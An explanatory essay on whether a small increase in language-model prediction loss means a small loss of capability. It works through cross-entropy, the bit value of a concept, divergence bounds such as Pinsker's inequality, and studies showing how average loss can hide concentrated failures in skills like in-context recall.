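# Whether a small increase in prediction loss means a small loss of capability

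## What is prediction loss, and what is a concept worth in bits?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its developers begin with pretraining, adjusting the model's parameters on a very large body of text until it assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Prediction loss is the average error that remains. Developers watch it closely because models with lower loss have generally also been better at reasoning, programming and mathematics.

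Some useful changes to a model raise its loss slightly. Engineers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and safety researchers try to remove concepts from it, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. To judge whether a small rise in average loss means a small loss of ability, we need to know what goes into the average and which abilities are in question.

### How developers measure prediction loss

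Predicting text well takes factual knowledge as well as grammar. *Language Models*, a guide for non-specialists (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), gives the example of a sentence that ends with the year the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. "1501" would be a fluent ending, but a model must encode the historical fact to put most of its probability on "1776". The training text needs no labels, since each token is the correct prediction from the tokens before it.

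*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) shows how to calculate prediction loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Averaging this over every token in a test text gives the prediction loss, technically called cross-entropy. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. The loss on a token is one bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, two bits if 1/4, and zero if the model predicted it with certainty.

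If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 to the four tokens of a text, its losses on them are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits. The total is 7 bits, so the average loss is 1.75 bits per token, or 1.21 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1. Some developers report "log-perplexity", which is the same as the loss.

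Measured prediction loss depends on the test text and on how that text is split into tokens. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported losses on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to the recent model, the loss fell from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token. Microsoft could compare its own model, which scored 0.819 nats, only because OpenAI let it use the same test text and both companies use the same tokenizer (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Microsoft suggested using bits per byte to compare models from companies with different tokenizers.

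No predictor can bring the loss to zero on ordinary text, because the text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after a certain phrase writers put "tea" three times in four and "coffee" the fourth time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities still averages 0.81 bits at that point. A model that gives each word one half averages 1 bit. The 0.81 bits are irreducible loss, and the remaining 0.19 are reducible loss, which better training could remove. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the general rule as an exact identity:

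loss = entropy of the next token given its context + average divergence of the model from the truth

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Training changes only the second term.

Nobody knows where the floor lies for real text. Researchers estimate it by training models with more and more compute, fitting a curve to their losses and reading off the level towards which the curve flattens. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) treats that level as an estimate of the entropy of the data, under assumptions about what would happen with unlimited data and compute. OpenAI lists the unknown floor as one weakness of loss as a metric. It makes it harder to judge whether an increase is small, because an increase that is small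 compared with the whole loss can be large compared with the reducible part, which is the part above the floor.

### The bit value of a concept

The same quantities put a price on a single concept. Write X for the next token, Z for the concept (whether a passage is sarcastic, say, or which of two characters is speaking), and S for everything else that the predictor may use. The best possible predictor with access to both S and Z has a loss of H(X|S,Z), the entropy of the next token once both are known. The best predictor restricted to S has a loss of H(X|S). The bit value of the concept is the difference, averaged over the tokens of the text:

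H(X|S) − H(X|S,Z) = I(X;Z|S)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the concept and the next token, which measures how much Z reveals about X beyond what S already does. It cannot be negative, since extra information never raises entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to measure the value of one more token of context. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) reaches the same expression for the contribution of one input feature to an ideal classifier.

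Suppose a concept matters at one token in 1,000 and saves 2 bits there, for example by raising the probability of the correct token from 1/8 to 1/2. Averaged over all tokens, the concept is worth 2/1,000, or 0.002 bits per token (about 0.0014 nats). Losing the concept would raise perplexity by about 0.14 per cent.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to OpenAI's published figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. 0.0014 nats is therefore a little over three weeks of progress at the older rate, or about three days at the newer one. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's test text consists of code, where a given concept may be more or less common than elsewhere.

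Most of what a model can learn from text probably reduces its average loss by an amount of this order or less. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) models the reducible loss as a sum over many separate learnable patterns, each weighted by how often it occurs, and assumes that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few very common patterns and many rare ones. Under this model, a very rare pattern has almost no effect on the average loss, even if it saves many bits at the few places where it applies. A concept's value in bits per token is its frequency multiplied by the bits it saves where it applies. A concept that saves 2 bits at one token in 1,000 therefore has the same value as one that saves 20 bits at one token in 10,000, although losing the second concept makes the correct token about a million times less likely where it applies.

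The definition of a concept's value in bits compares the best predictor that has the concept with the best predictor that lacks it, so it assumes that everything else has adjusted to the concept's absence. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) distinguishes two experiments that differ in whether the model can adjust. In feature ablation, the experimenter trains a second model without the feature and compares the losses. In a permutation test, the experimenter keeps the original model and scrambles the feature's values. Blocking a concept inside a finished language model is closer to scrambling, and the loss may rise by more than the bit value because the rest of the network learned to rely on the concept.

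The bit values of individual concepts also can't be added to get their combined value. If two clues both reveal that a passage is about to switch into French, removing either one doesn't increase prediction loss, because the other remains, but removing both increases it by the full value of knowing about the switch. A developer who tested a hundred concepts one at a time and found that removing each increased loss only slightly would have learned little about the effect of removing all hundred.

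### When the context already settles the matter

If S determines Z, the bit value of Z is zero, because knowing Z adds nothing to S and H(X|S,Z) equals H(X|S). This creates a puzzle for language models. Every inference a model draws while reading is a function of the preceding text and the model's parameters. When S includes all of that text, an ideal predictor could rederive any such inference, so the formula assigns each one a value of zero bits.

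*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by dropping the assumption of unlimited computing power. In Shannon's theory, an intercepted encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with infinite computing power could decrypt it. But the encrypted message is almost useless to any real reader. The paper fixes a predictive family, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use, and defines entropy relative to that family as the lowest average loss that any member can achieve. Usable information is the drop in that loss when the observer receives an extra input. These definitions give Shannon's quantities when the family is unrestricted, but when it is restricted, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

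A check digit shows the difference for a single token. Suppose a text contains a long account number followed by a final digit calculated from all the others. The earlier digits determine the last one, so in Shannon's terms the concept "result of the check calculation" is worth nothing. A predictor that cannot do the calculation must treat the ten possible digits as about equally likely, so its loss on the final digit is about 3.3 bits. Giving it the result reduces that loss to zero, so for that predictor the concept is worth about 3.3 bits at every check digit.

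*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to the case needed here, in which the observer already has other information. Its quantity has the same form as the bit value, with both entropies taken relative to a limited family of predictors. To estimate it, the researchers train one small predictor on a baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the added information, then take the difference between their scores. They applied the method to grammatical labels rather than next tokens. Even in this simple case, the value of a piece of information depends on what the predictor already has. In the top layer of ELMo, an early language model, the usable information about parts of speech was 0.16 bits when they only subtracted the baseline's score, and 0.20 bits when they let the predictor see the baseline as well.

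A trained network can do only a limited amount of calculation per token, so the increase in its loss when a concept is removed measures usable information. An increase of zero is therefore ambiguous. The model may not have been using the concept, or it may have rebuilt the concept from other clues in the text after retraining, in which case the removal failed.

### The argument from blocked inferences

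The question of capability starts from the argument that a predictor barred from representing an informative inference must predict worse. Blocking the inference leaves a smaller set of permitted predictors, and the best member of that set cannot beat the best member of the larger set that contains it. Xu and colleagues prove this property, which they call monotonicity. The loss strictly rises only if the inference carries information about coming tokens that no permitted calculation can recover.

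The conclusion applies to the best achievable average loss. A model trained on limited data can sometimes improve when restricted, because a very flexible model may fit chance patterns in its training text. A restriction can also raise or lower the loss on individual tokens. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usable information in a single instance can be negative, meaning that the predictor would have done better there by ignoring the input. For example, a reader who is good at recognising sarcasm will sometimes be surprised by a writer who is sincere.

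Within those limits, the argument determines whether loss rises or falls, and the bit value determines by how much, but neither covers performance on tasks. Loss scores each token by the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and weights it by how often it occurs in the test text. A capability test counts how often the model succeeds at a particular task, which may be rare in the text or may depend on a few tokens among thousands of routine ones.

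People nevertheless draw opposite conclusions about capability from the loss. A concept that matters at one token in 1,000 has its entire effect at that token, and if those tokens cluster in one kind of work, so does the damage from removing the concept. Some people argue that removal is harmless because it adds only 0.002 bits to a loss of roughly 1.1, an increase of less than a fifth of one per cent. That argument assumes that the damage spreads thinly over everything the model does.

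"Any cost harms ability" draws on the history of the models. Loss on OpenAI's test text fell by 0.23 nats between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced new mathematics, so differences in loss that look negligible have accompanied large differences in capability. OpenAI adds that as losses approach the floor, smaller reductions will correspond to larger increases in intelligence. If the floor for that text were 0.66 nats, a figure chosen only for illustration, a model at 0.76 nats would have 0.10 nats of reducible loss left. Our 0.0014 nats would be 1.4 per cent of that, compared with 0.2 per cent of the total loss.

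That history compares entire models that differed in size, data and design, so it can't show what happens when someone removes one concept from one model. Mowshowitz accepts that loss and mathematical skill moved together, but asks how much of the correlation arises because "everything is always improving over time". Taken literally, the claim that "any cost harms ability" is certain to be true only of the ability to predict the affected tokens. What a small increase in loss guarantees about any other task is a separate mathematical question.

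### Three senses of capability

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capability". Here it means the rate at which a model succeeds at a stated task under stated conditions, and the same model can be judged differently if the conditions change.

People usually ask a model a question once and use the answer. Other users can make many attempts, provided that they can recognise a good answer, for example with a program that checks proofs or a set of tests for computer code. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This chance depends on coverage, the amount of probability that the model gives to good answers. Suppose that removing a concept cuts p from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The model still fails on almost every single attempt, and a short test would probably detect no change. Over 100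 attempts, however, the chance of success drops from 63 to 39 per cent. A user with a reliable checker can restore it by doubling the attempts to 200, at twice the cost.

A model's capability also depends on the training that follows pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Raschka says that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training gives the model access to it. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Models with similar pretraining loss can therefore differ widely in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same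 pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Further training after a concept is removed can also change the effect of the removal. The model may relearn the concept, so that an apparent loss of ability proves temporary. Or it may fail to develop a skill that it would have built on that concept, and tests run right after the removal would not detect this because the skill did not yet exist.

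## What does a small loss increase guarantee about performance?

The simplest guarantee that information theory offers about performance applies only to a perfect predictor, which no real model is. Suppose a model's probabilities are exactly the true ones, P, so its loss is at the floor. Someone then alters the model so that its probabilities become Q. The original model had no divergence from the truth, so by the identity given earlier, the whole increase in loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P. If the loss rises by 0.001 bits per token, the altered model diverges from the truth by an average of 0.001 bits per token.

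### From divergence to success rates

A capability test splits the possible answers into a set S that counts as correct and a remainder that doesn't. If both models answer by sampling from their probabilities, the ideal model succeeds with probability P(S) and the altered one with probability Q(S). Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between them, whatever the set S may be:

P(S) − Q(S) ≤ √(D/2)

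D is the KL divergence, in nats, between two distributions over answers, and p and q are their probabilities of success. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) proves in two steps that D is at least 2(p − q)². A short calculation proves the inequality when success and failure are the only outcomes. Sorting a larger set of answers into successes and failures cannot increase the divergence, so the inequality also holds for any set of answers.

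For a one-token answer, a loss increase of 0.001 bits (0.00069 nats) can lower the success rate by at most about 2 percentage points. Some tasks come very close to this limit. A fall from 50 to 48.1 per cent raises the loss by almost exactly 0.001 bits, and Canonne uses such a nearly fair coin to show that nobody can improve the constant in the inequality. The limit is proportional to the square root of the loss increase, so a loss increase 100 times smaller lowers the limit only tenfold.

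The divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the ideal model would write. At 0.001 bits per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a total divergence of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits the fall in success rate to 59 percentage points. A fall nearly that large, from 85 to 28.6 per cent, is possible with a divergence of just under 1 bit. All of that divergence could occur at one decisive token, with the altered model matching the ideal model's predictions at the other 999.

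Above 2 nats, which the example reaches at about 2,900 tokens, Pinsker's inequality allows a fall of more than 100 points and so tells us nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still works there:

P(S) − Q(S) ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

The right-hand side of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality never reaches 1. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter limit up to a total of 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter beyond that. At a loss increase of 0.001 bits per token, the crossover comes at about 2,300 tokens. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the total increase is 10 bits, and the bound allows success to fall by as much as 99.95 percentage points.

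| Tokens in the answer | Total divergence | Largest possible fall in success | Largest fall if the ideal model always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 bits | 1.9 points | 0.07 points |
| 100 | 0.1 bits | 19 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 59 points | 50 points |
| 10,000 | 10 bits | 99.95 points | 99.9 points |

The last column covers tasks on which the ideal model is certain to succeed. The altered model's success rate is then at least 2 to the power of minus the total divergence in bits, which is a much better guarantee for short answers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows the same contrast for systems that learn by copying an expert, including text generators. The copy's shortfall is at most proportional to the squared Hellinger distance if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, but it can grow with the square root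 of that quantity if the expert acts partly at random. The squared Hellinger distance is another measure of the difference between two distributions, and it never exceeds the KL divergence.

### How an average can hide a concentrated loss

The calculations above assume that each token of the answer has the average loss increase, but the increase may fall mainly on one kind of text. Suppose a task supplies a share *a* of the tokens in the test text, and the average loss rises by *d*. An ideal model already predicts every kind of text as well as possible, so altering it can't lower the loss on other text to offset damage to the task. The average loss increase on the task's tokens is therefore at most *d*/*a*.

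If the task's share of tokens, *a*, is 0.0001, or 100 in every million, the average loss can rise by only 0.001 bits per token while the loss on the task rises by 10 bits per token. That divides the probability of the correct token by about 1,000. One task token then has as much divergence as 10,000 tokens at the average increase, so a small average increase guarantees almost nothing, even about one-token answers. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives a similar case, in which a task that makes up a thousandth of the text has 1,000 times the average error and everything else has none.

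By the same calculation, a task would have to make up about 3.5 per cent of the test text to guarantee that success on its one-token answers falls by no more than 10 percentage points. Most specialised subjects probably make up far less.

The share *a* is the right figure only if the task has the same mix of contexts as the passages that represent it in the test text. Usually it doesn't, since examiners choose hard or unusual questions. To allow for this, Saunshi and colleagues compare the two distributions context by context. Write p_L(s) for the probability of context s in the text and p_T(s) for its probability in the task, and let γ be the largest number for which

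p_L(s) ≥ γ · p_T(s) for every context s

The increase on the task is then at most *d*/γ. When the task is a slice of the text, γ equals *a*. Suppose instead that arithmetic makes up 1 per cent of the text, 2 per cent of this arithmetic involves four-digit numbers, and the test contains only such problems. Then γ is 0.0002, so an average increase of 0.001 bits per token allows an increase of up to 5 bits per token on the test. The limit would be 0.1 bits if the test had the same mix of arithmetic as the text. If the test includes any context that never occurs in the text, γ is zero and there is no limit.

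A similar condition applies to text that the model writes itself, because each new token depends on earlier tokens that the model generated. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) assumes that no context is more than C times as common in the model's own output as in the training text. It also assumes that only a limited set of tokens is plausible at each point, meaning that they have a probability above zero under the true distribution. The share of plausible tokens in the model's output is then at least 1 − Cε, where ε is the model's excess loss in nats. For an excess loss of 0.001 bits, this lower bound is 99.93 per cent if C is 1 and 93 per cent if C is 100. However, the theorem guarantees little about whether an answer is right, because a plausible token is only one that a writer might have used.

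### Real models start above the floor

A real model already has excess loss before anyone alters it, so the increase after an alteration is the difference between the original and altered models' divergences from the true distribution. That difference doesn't measure how far the two models are from each other.

Suppose two models are tested on text that is 1 per cent arithmetic and 1 per cent verse. Model A predicts arithmetic perfectly but is 2 bits per token above the floor on verse, and the reverse is true of model B. On everything else, both are 0.1 bits per token above the floor. Both therefore average 0.118 bits per token above it, so their overall losses are the same. But on a sum with a five-digit answer, at one token per digit, model A always succeeds, while model B gives each correct digit a probability of one quarter and gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts.

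Altering a model and then retraining it could turn one kind of model into the other. If model A became 2 bits per token worse at arithmetic and 1.9 bits better at verse, its average loss would rise by 0.001 bits. If an ideal predictor's loss rose by that much, it could be at most 0.1 bits per token worse at arithmetic. Unlike an ideal predictor, model A had room to improve, so its gain on verse would offset most of the damage to arithmetic in the average. How much trained models with equal loss differ has to be measured.

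The guarantee is also much weaker for a real model, because it already has excess loss. The model in the previous section's illustration was 0.10 nats above an assumed floor. By Pinsker's inequality, that model is within about 22 points of the ideal predictor on a one-token answer. After a further increase of 0.001 bits, the altered model is still within about 22 points of the ideal, but the two models could err in opposite directions and so differ by as much as 45 points. On answers of 20 tokens, the total excess reaches 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee.

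An ideal predictor of human text reproduces human mistakes as often as people make them, so a model can differ from it by being right more often or less often. Suppose the writers of the test text answer a certain yes-or-no question correctly half the time. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 71 per cent and a model that gives it 29 per cent both have a loss 0.097 nats above the lowest possible, although the first is right far more often.

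A developer can get a useful guarantee by comparing the two models directly. The original model answers the task's questions, and the developer records the probability each model assigns to every token of those answers. The average difference in log-probability estimates the altered model's divergence from the original, and Pinsker's inequality then applies with the original model in place of the ideal one. The comparison uses the task's own questions because averaging over general text would bring back the dilution problem.

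When no model in the permitted set can represent the true distribution, next-token training can fail to select a model that is close to it over whole answers, even if the set contains one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where this happens, and where the selected model's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution grows in proportion to the answer's length until it reaches a ceiling. The paper also proves that no training objective that adds up token-by-token losses can avoid this growth in every case. The problem does not arise when the permitted set contains the true distribution.

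Blocking an informative concept can create this situation, because the true distribution may depend on an inference that no permitted model can make. Retraining then finds the permitted model with the lowest loss, which may not be the one that writes the best whole answers. These worst-case constructions don't show how often ordinary training results in a poor choice of model.

### A guarantee for text classification

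Saunshi and colleagues proved one of the few theorems that link a language model's loss to its success on a recognisable task. They considered classification problems such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. One way to do this with a language model is to add "This movie is" to the end of the review and see whether the model gives more probability to words like "good" or to words like "boring". More generally, a linear classifier gives each possible next word a weight, multiplies the weights by the model's probabilities and adds up the results. The theorem limits how badly the best such classifier can do:

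classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here ε is the model's excess loss in nats, and γ is the density ratio defined above. B and τ describe the task. A linear classifier with weights no larger than B must be able to achieve a classification loss of τ or less using the true next-word probabilities. Both B and τ are small when the task is easy to restate as completing a sentence. If the words that indicate the answer together have only a tenth of the probability, B has to be about 10 for the classifier to separate the classes clearly.

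The proof uses the same steps as the earlier bounds. Pinsker's inequality bounds the errors in the predicted probabilities in terms of the excess loss, γ relates those errors on general text to errors on the reviews, and the limit on the weights restricts how much the classifier can magnify them. The resulting bound on the error grows with the square root of the excess loss.

Suppose that ε is 0.001 bits and that B and γ are both 1. The second term then adds 0.04 to the bound on classification loss. If B is 10, it adds 0.37. If B is 1 but reviews like those in the test make up only a thousandth of the text, it adds 1.18. That last guarantee is worthless under the hinge loss, one of the measures the theorem allows, because a classifier that ignored the review and always returned zero would score 1. The term is also large for a model whose loss is well above the floor. With an excess of 0.10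 nats, it is 0.45 even when B and γ are both 1.

Experiments with a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, support the idea that sentence completion can solve such tasks. A linear classifier that used only the model's probabilities for about 30 relevant words classified 82.6 per cent of sentences from film reviews correctly, and 85.4 per cent when Saunshi and colleagues added a prompt. A classifier that used the model's internal features scored 87.5 per cent without the prompt and 89.4 per cent with it. The theorem therefore describes something real models do, but it doesn't extend to writing a proof or planning a project, where success depends on many tokens in a row and the answer doesn't come from a linear classifier.

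### Wrong answers with almost no loss

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that low loss on an answer doesn't mean the answer is right. The proof uses a simple task in which a model must exactly copy a string of zeros and ones. It covers decoder-only Transformers, the usual design for language models, with a class of position encodings that includes most of those in common use. It assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token.

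The argument starts from an earlier result that, in these networks, changing one symbol in a long enough input barely changes the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model copies a long string of zeros correctly and with great confidence. If we change one of the zeros to a one, the probabilities remain almost the same, so the model still writes all zeros and gets the copy wrong, but at only one position. The loss there is large but finite, so its average over the whole string is as small as we like if the string is long enough. If the model is certain of the original string, its log-perplexity on the string it copies wrongly tends to zero as the string gets longer.

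The dilution problem can also arise within a single answer. Suppose that a model copies a string of 20,000 tokens with one mistake, and that it gives the correct token at that position a probability of about one in a million. This adds about 20 bits to the total loss but only 0.001 bits per token, yet the copy is wrong and would fail an exact-match test.

Veličković and colleagues observed this pattern in a small Transformer they trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the original and changed strings converged, while the probability of copying the changed string correctly fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer. The theorem shows that every sufficiently confident model of this kind has such failures, but not how many of them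 a user would meet in ordinary work.

Confidence can also separate loss from accuracy when there is only one token to predict and no averaging over a long answer. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*, and is right a fraction *r* of the time. Its average loss is

−r log c − (1 − r) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with 80 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.72 bits. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time with 99 per cent confidence has a loss of 1.01 bits, because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss. At 99 per cent confidence, it would have the lower loss only if it were right more than 89 per cent of the time. Too little confidence can also give the more accurate model a higher loss. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with 60 per cent confidence has a higher loss than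 one that is right 75 per cent of the time with 75 per cent confidence.

To find out whether this happens in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to report whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy of it every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On 128-bit strings, a harder version of the same task, the correlation was positive, so copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the highest losses because it gave its answers high probability even when they were wrong.

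### Why a missing guarantee doesn't show damage

All of these inequalities set an upper limit on the damage, which can be anywhere from zero to that limit. If an alteration lowers a model's probability for a correct token from 90 to 60 per cent, the loss on that token rises by 0.58 bits, which is large by the standards of this section. But the correct token is still the most probable, so a model that always outputs its most probable token gives the same answer as before.

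The dilution bound also describes an extreme case, in which the entire loss increase falls on one task. Saunshi and colleagues point out that if a model's errors are random and don't depend on the context, a task has about the same error as the rest of the text, however rare the task is. They prove a version of their theorem that replaces γ with a measure of how much the model's errors actually concentrate on the task. This is less reassuring about removing a concept than about a general change such as light compression, because removal is meant to cause errors in particular contexts. Removal could still leave a neighbouring skill intact if that skill never relied on the concept.

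There is also evidence that whole models depart from the ideal in similar ways. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same perplexity obtain the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities in advance. If that holds widely, something about how developers train models keeps them away from the extreme cases, although the definition of loss doesn't require it. The pattern may not hold when developers deliberately remove a skill, because that departs from ordinary training. For a skill that supplies one token in 10,000, an average increase of 0.001 bits is consistent with no damage to the skill and with a thousandfold drop in the probability of each of its correct tokens. Developers have to test the skill itself to find out which has happened.

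## How can knowledge worth little on average be indispensable?

At the end of a detective novel, the detective gathers the suspects and names the murderer. A reader can predict the name by following the plot, but can only guess it from the author's style. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used this example to argue that predicting the next word well can require real understanding, in a public conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* dates Sutskever's remarks on the subject to March 2023.

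If there are ten equally likely suspects, a model that guesses has a loss of about 3.3 bits at the murderer's name. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.00003 bits per token, about a sixtieth of the value of the concept in our earlier example. Average loss would be almost the same whether or not the model had solved the crime.

Following the plot is worth somewhat more than this, because it also helps a model predict who will lie and which alibi will prove false. But naming the murderer correctly is weak evidence that the model understood the plot. Its training data may include reviews that give away the ending, or it may have learned that the murderer is usually the least likely suspect.

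### Are the last bits the deepest?

Gwern Branwen made a more general argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's GPT-3. Early in training, a model learns which letters are common, and its loss falls from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers the loss to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together lowers it below 3. Later improvements are much smaller. Guessing at random between "he" and "she" in a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, instead of always choosing the right pronoun, adds less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen estimates that errors corrected later still, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling her alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

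Branwen estimated that people could predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and that models were still more than 0.4 bits above that. He thought the remaining bits contained causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to follow other people's schemes, and concluded that "the last bits are deepest". He quotes Collobert and colleagues, who asked in 2011 whether a model could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2 bits per character that separated people from simple statistical predictors. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* also suggests that small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable.

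Branwen compares this to human decisions. Almost everyone handles everyday actions well, but a single bad choice among millions can put someone in jail. A small average improvement in judgement matters a great deal if it comes from making those rare choices better.

The pronoun example shows that an important skill can reduce average loss very little. It doesn't show that most of the remaining loss comes from lacking such skills, because a model can also lower its loss by memorising more names, quotations and obscure facts. Branwen lists this among his reasons for doubt. He had never found the argument convincing in the abstract, but GPT-3's results persuaded him. A loss increase of 0.001 bits per token could therefore come from forgotten trivia or damaged reasoning, and the only way to tell is to look at which tokens became harder to predict.

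### Recalling what the text said earlier

Transformers use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with every earlier one. This takes a lot of computation on long texts, so researchers have designed alternatives that need less. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models of five designs on the same data to find out what the alternatives do worse than attention. One of the designs, Hyena, combines earlier tokens mainly through patterns fixed during training. A Hyena model with 158 million parameters had a perplexity of 11.60, compared with 11.01 for an attention model with 125 million, which is a difference in loss of only 0.075 bits per token.

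Arora and colleagues then separated the tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the same text. If an article has already mentioned Tim Rice, a model can use that mention to predict "Rice" after the next "Tim". They counted a token as recall if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text but no more than 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excluded common phrases that a model could have memorised.

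These recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text. The attention model had a perplexity of 2.16 on them and Hyena had 5.00, a difference of 1.2 bits per token. Hyena was slightly better on the rest of the text. Recall accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between attention and the gated-convolution designs, the family that includes Hyena. A convolution model without gating was worse at everything, and recall accounted for only about 40 per cent of its gap.

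Making the models larger did not remove the weakness. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters was still worse at recall than an attention model with 70 million. But when Arora and colleagues let a simple convolution model look back at repeated pairs, in fewer than a tenth of its layers, it closed more than 80 per cent of the recall gap and overtook the Transformer on overall perplexity. This is good evidence that the weakness came from lacking that ability.

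*Zoology* therefore shows that nearly all of a small average difference can come from one skill. However, recall is worth nearly 40 times as much on average as the concept in our example, because a disadvantage of 1.2 bits on 6.4 per cent of tokens adds almost 0.08 bits per token to the average loss.

Some uses of recall are much rarer in ordinary text, and for these, average loss can even rank models in the wrong order. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compares Transformers with state space models, which compress all earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The paper proves that a state space model cannot reliably copy a random string with more information than its memory can hold. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, so a model with a memory of 1,400 bits would fail to copy more than half of all such strings. A small Transformer can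 copy far longer strings because it can still access the original.

The same researchers tested two existing families of models, the Pythia Transformers and the Mamba state space models. The two families share the same training text and tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at a given size. In one test, the researchers gave each model an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). Mamba was also much worse at copying passages of ordinary English, even though the large Mamba models had enough memory in principle to store them.

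Looking up a ten-digit phone number can reduce a model's prediction loss on that number by up to 33 bits. If ordinary text required one such lookup per million tokens, the ability would reduce average loss by about 0.00003 bits per token, and a model without it could more than make up the difference by predicting everything else very slightly better.

These results compare models with different designs, rather than one model before and after it lost a skill. The Transformers also did not do better in every comparison. When Jelassi and colleagues trained small models on a task that gave the question before the text, the state space models could identify the answer while processing the text, and they did better than most of the Transformers.

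### Counting only the tokens that matter

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts. Perplexity mostly reflected how well a model used the nearest words, although developers often used it to show that a model could handle long documents.

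In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether perplexity's fault lay in the logarithmic score or in averaging it over every token. They began with a test in which a model must find a number on a particular line of a long list. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question. Perplexity on the number closely tracked the model's accuracy, but perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

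Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so the researchers found the important tokens by having a strong model predict each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counted as a key token if the full text made it more than 7.4 times as likely as the shortened text did and gave it a probability of at least 13.5 per cent. The second condition removed tokens that were hard to predict even with the full text. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens depended this strongly on distant text.

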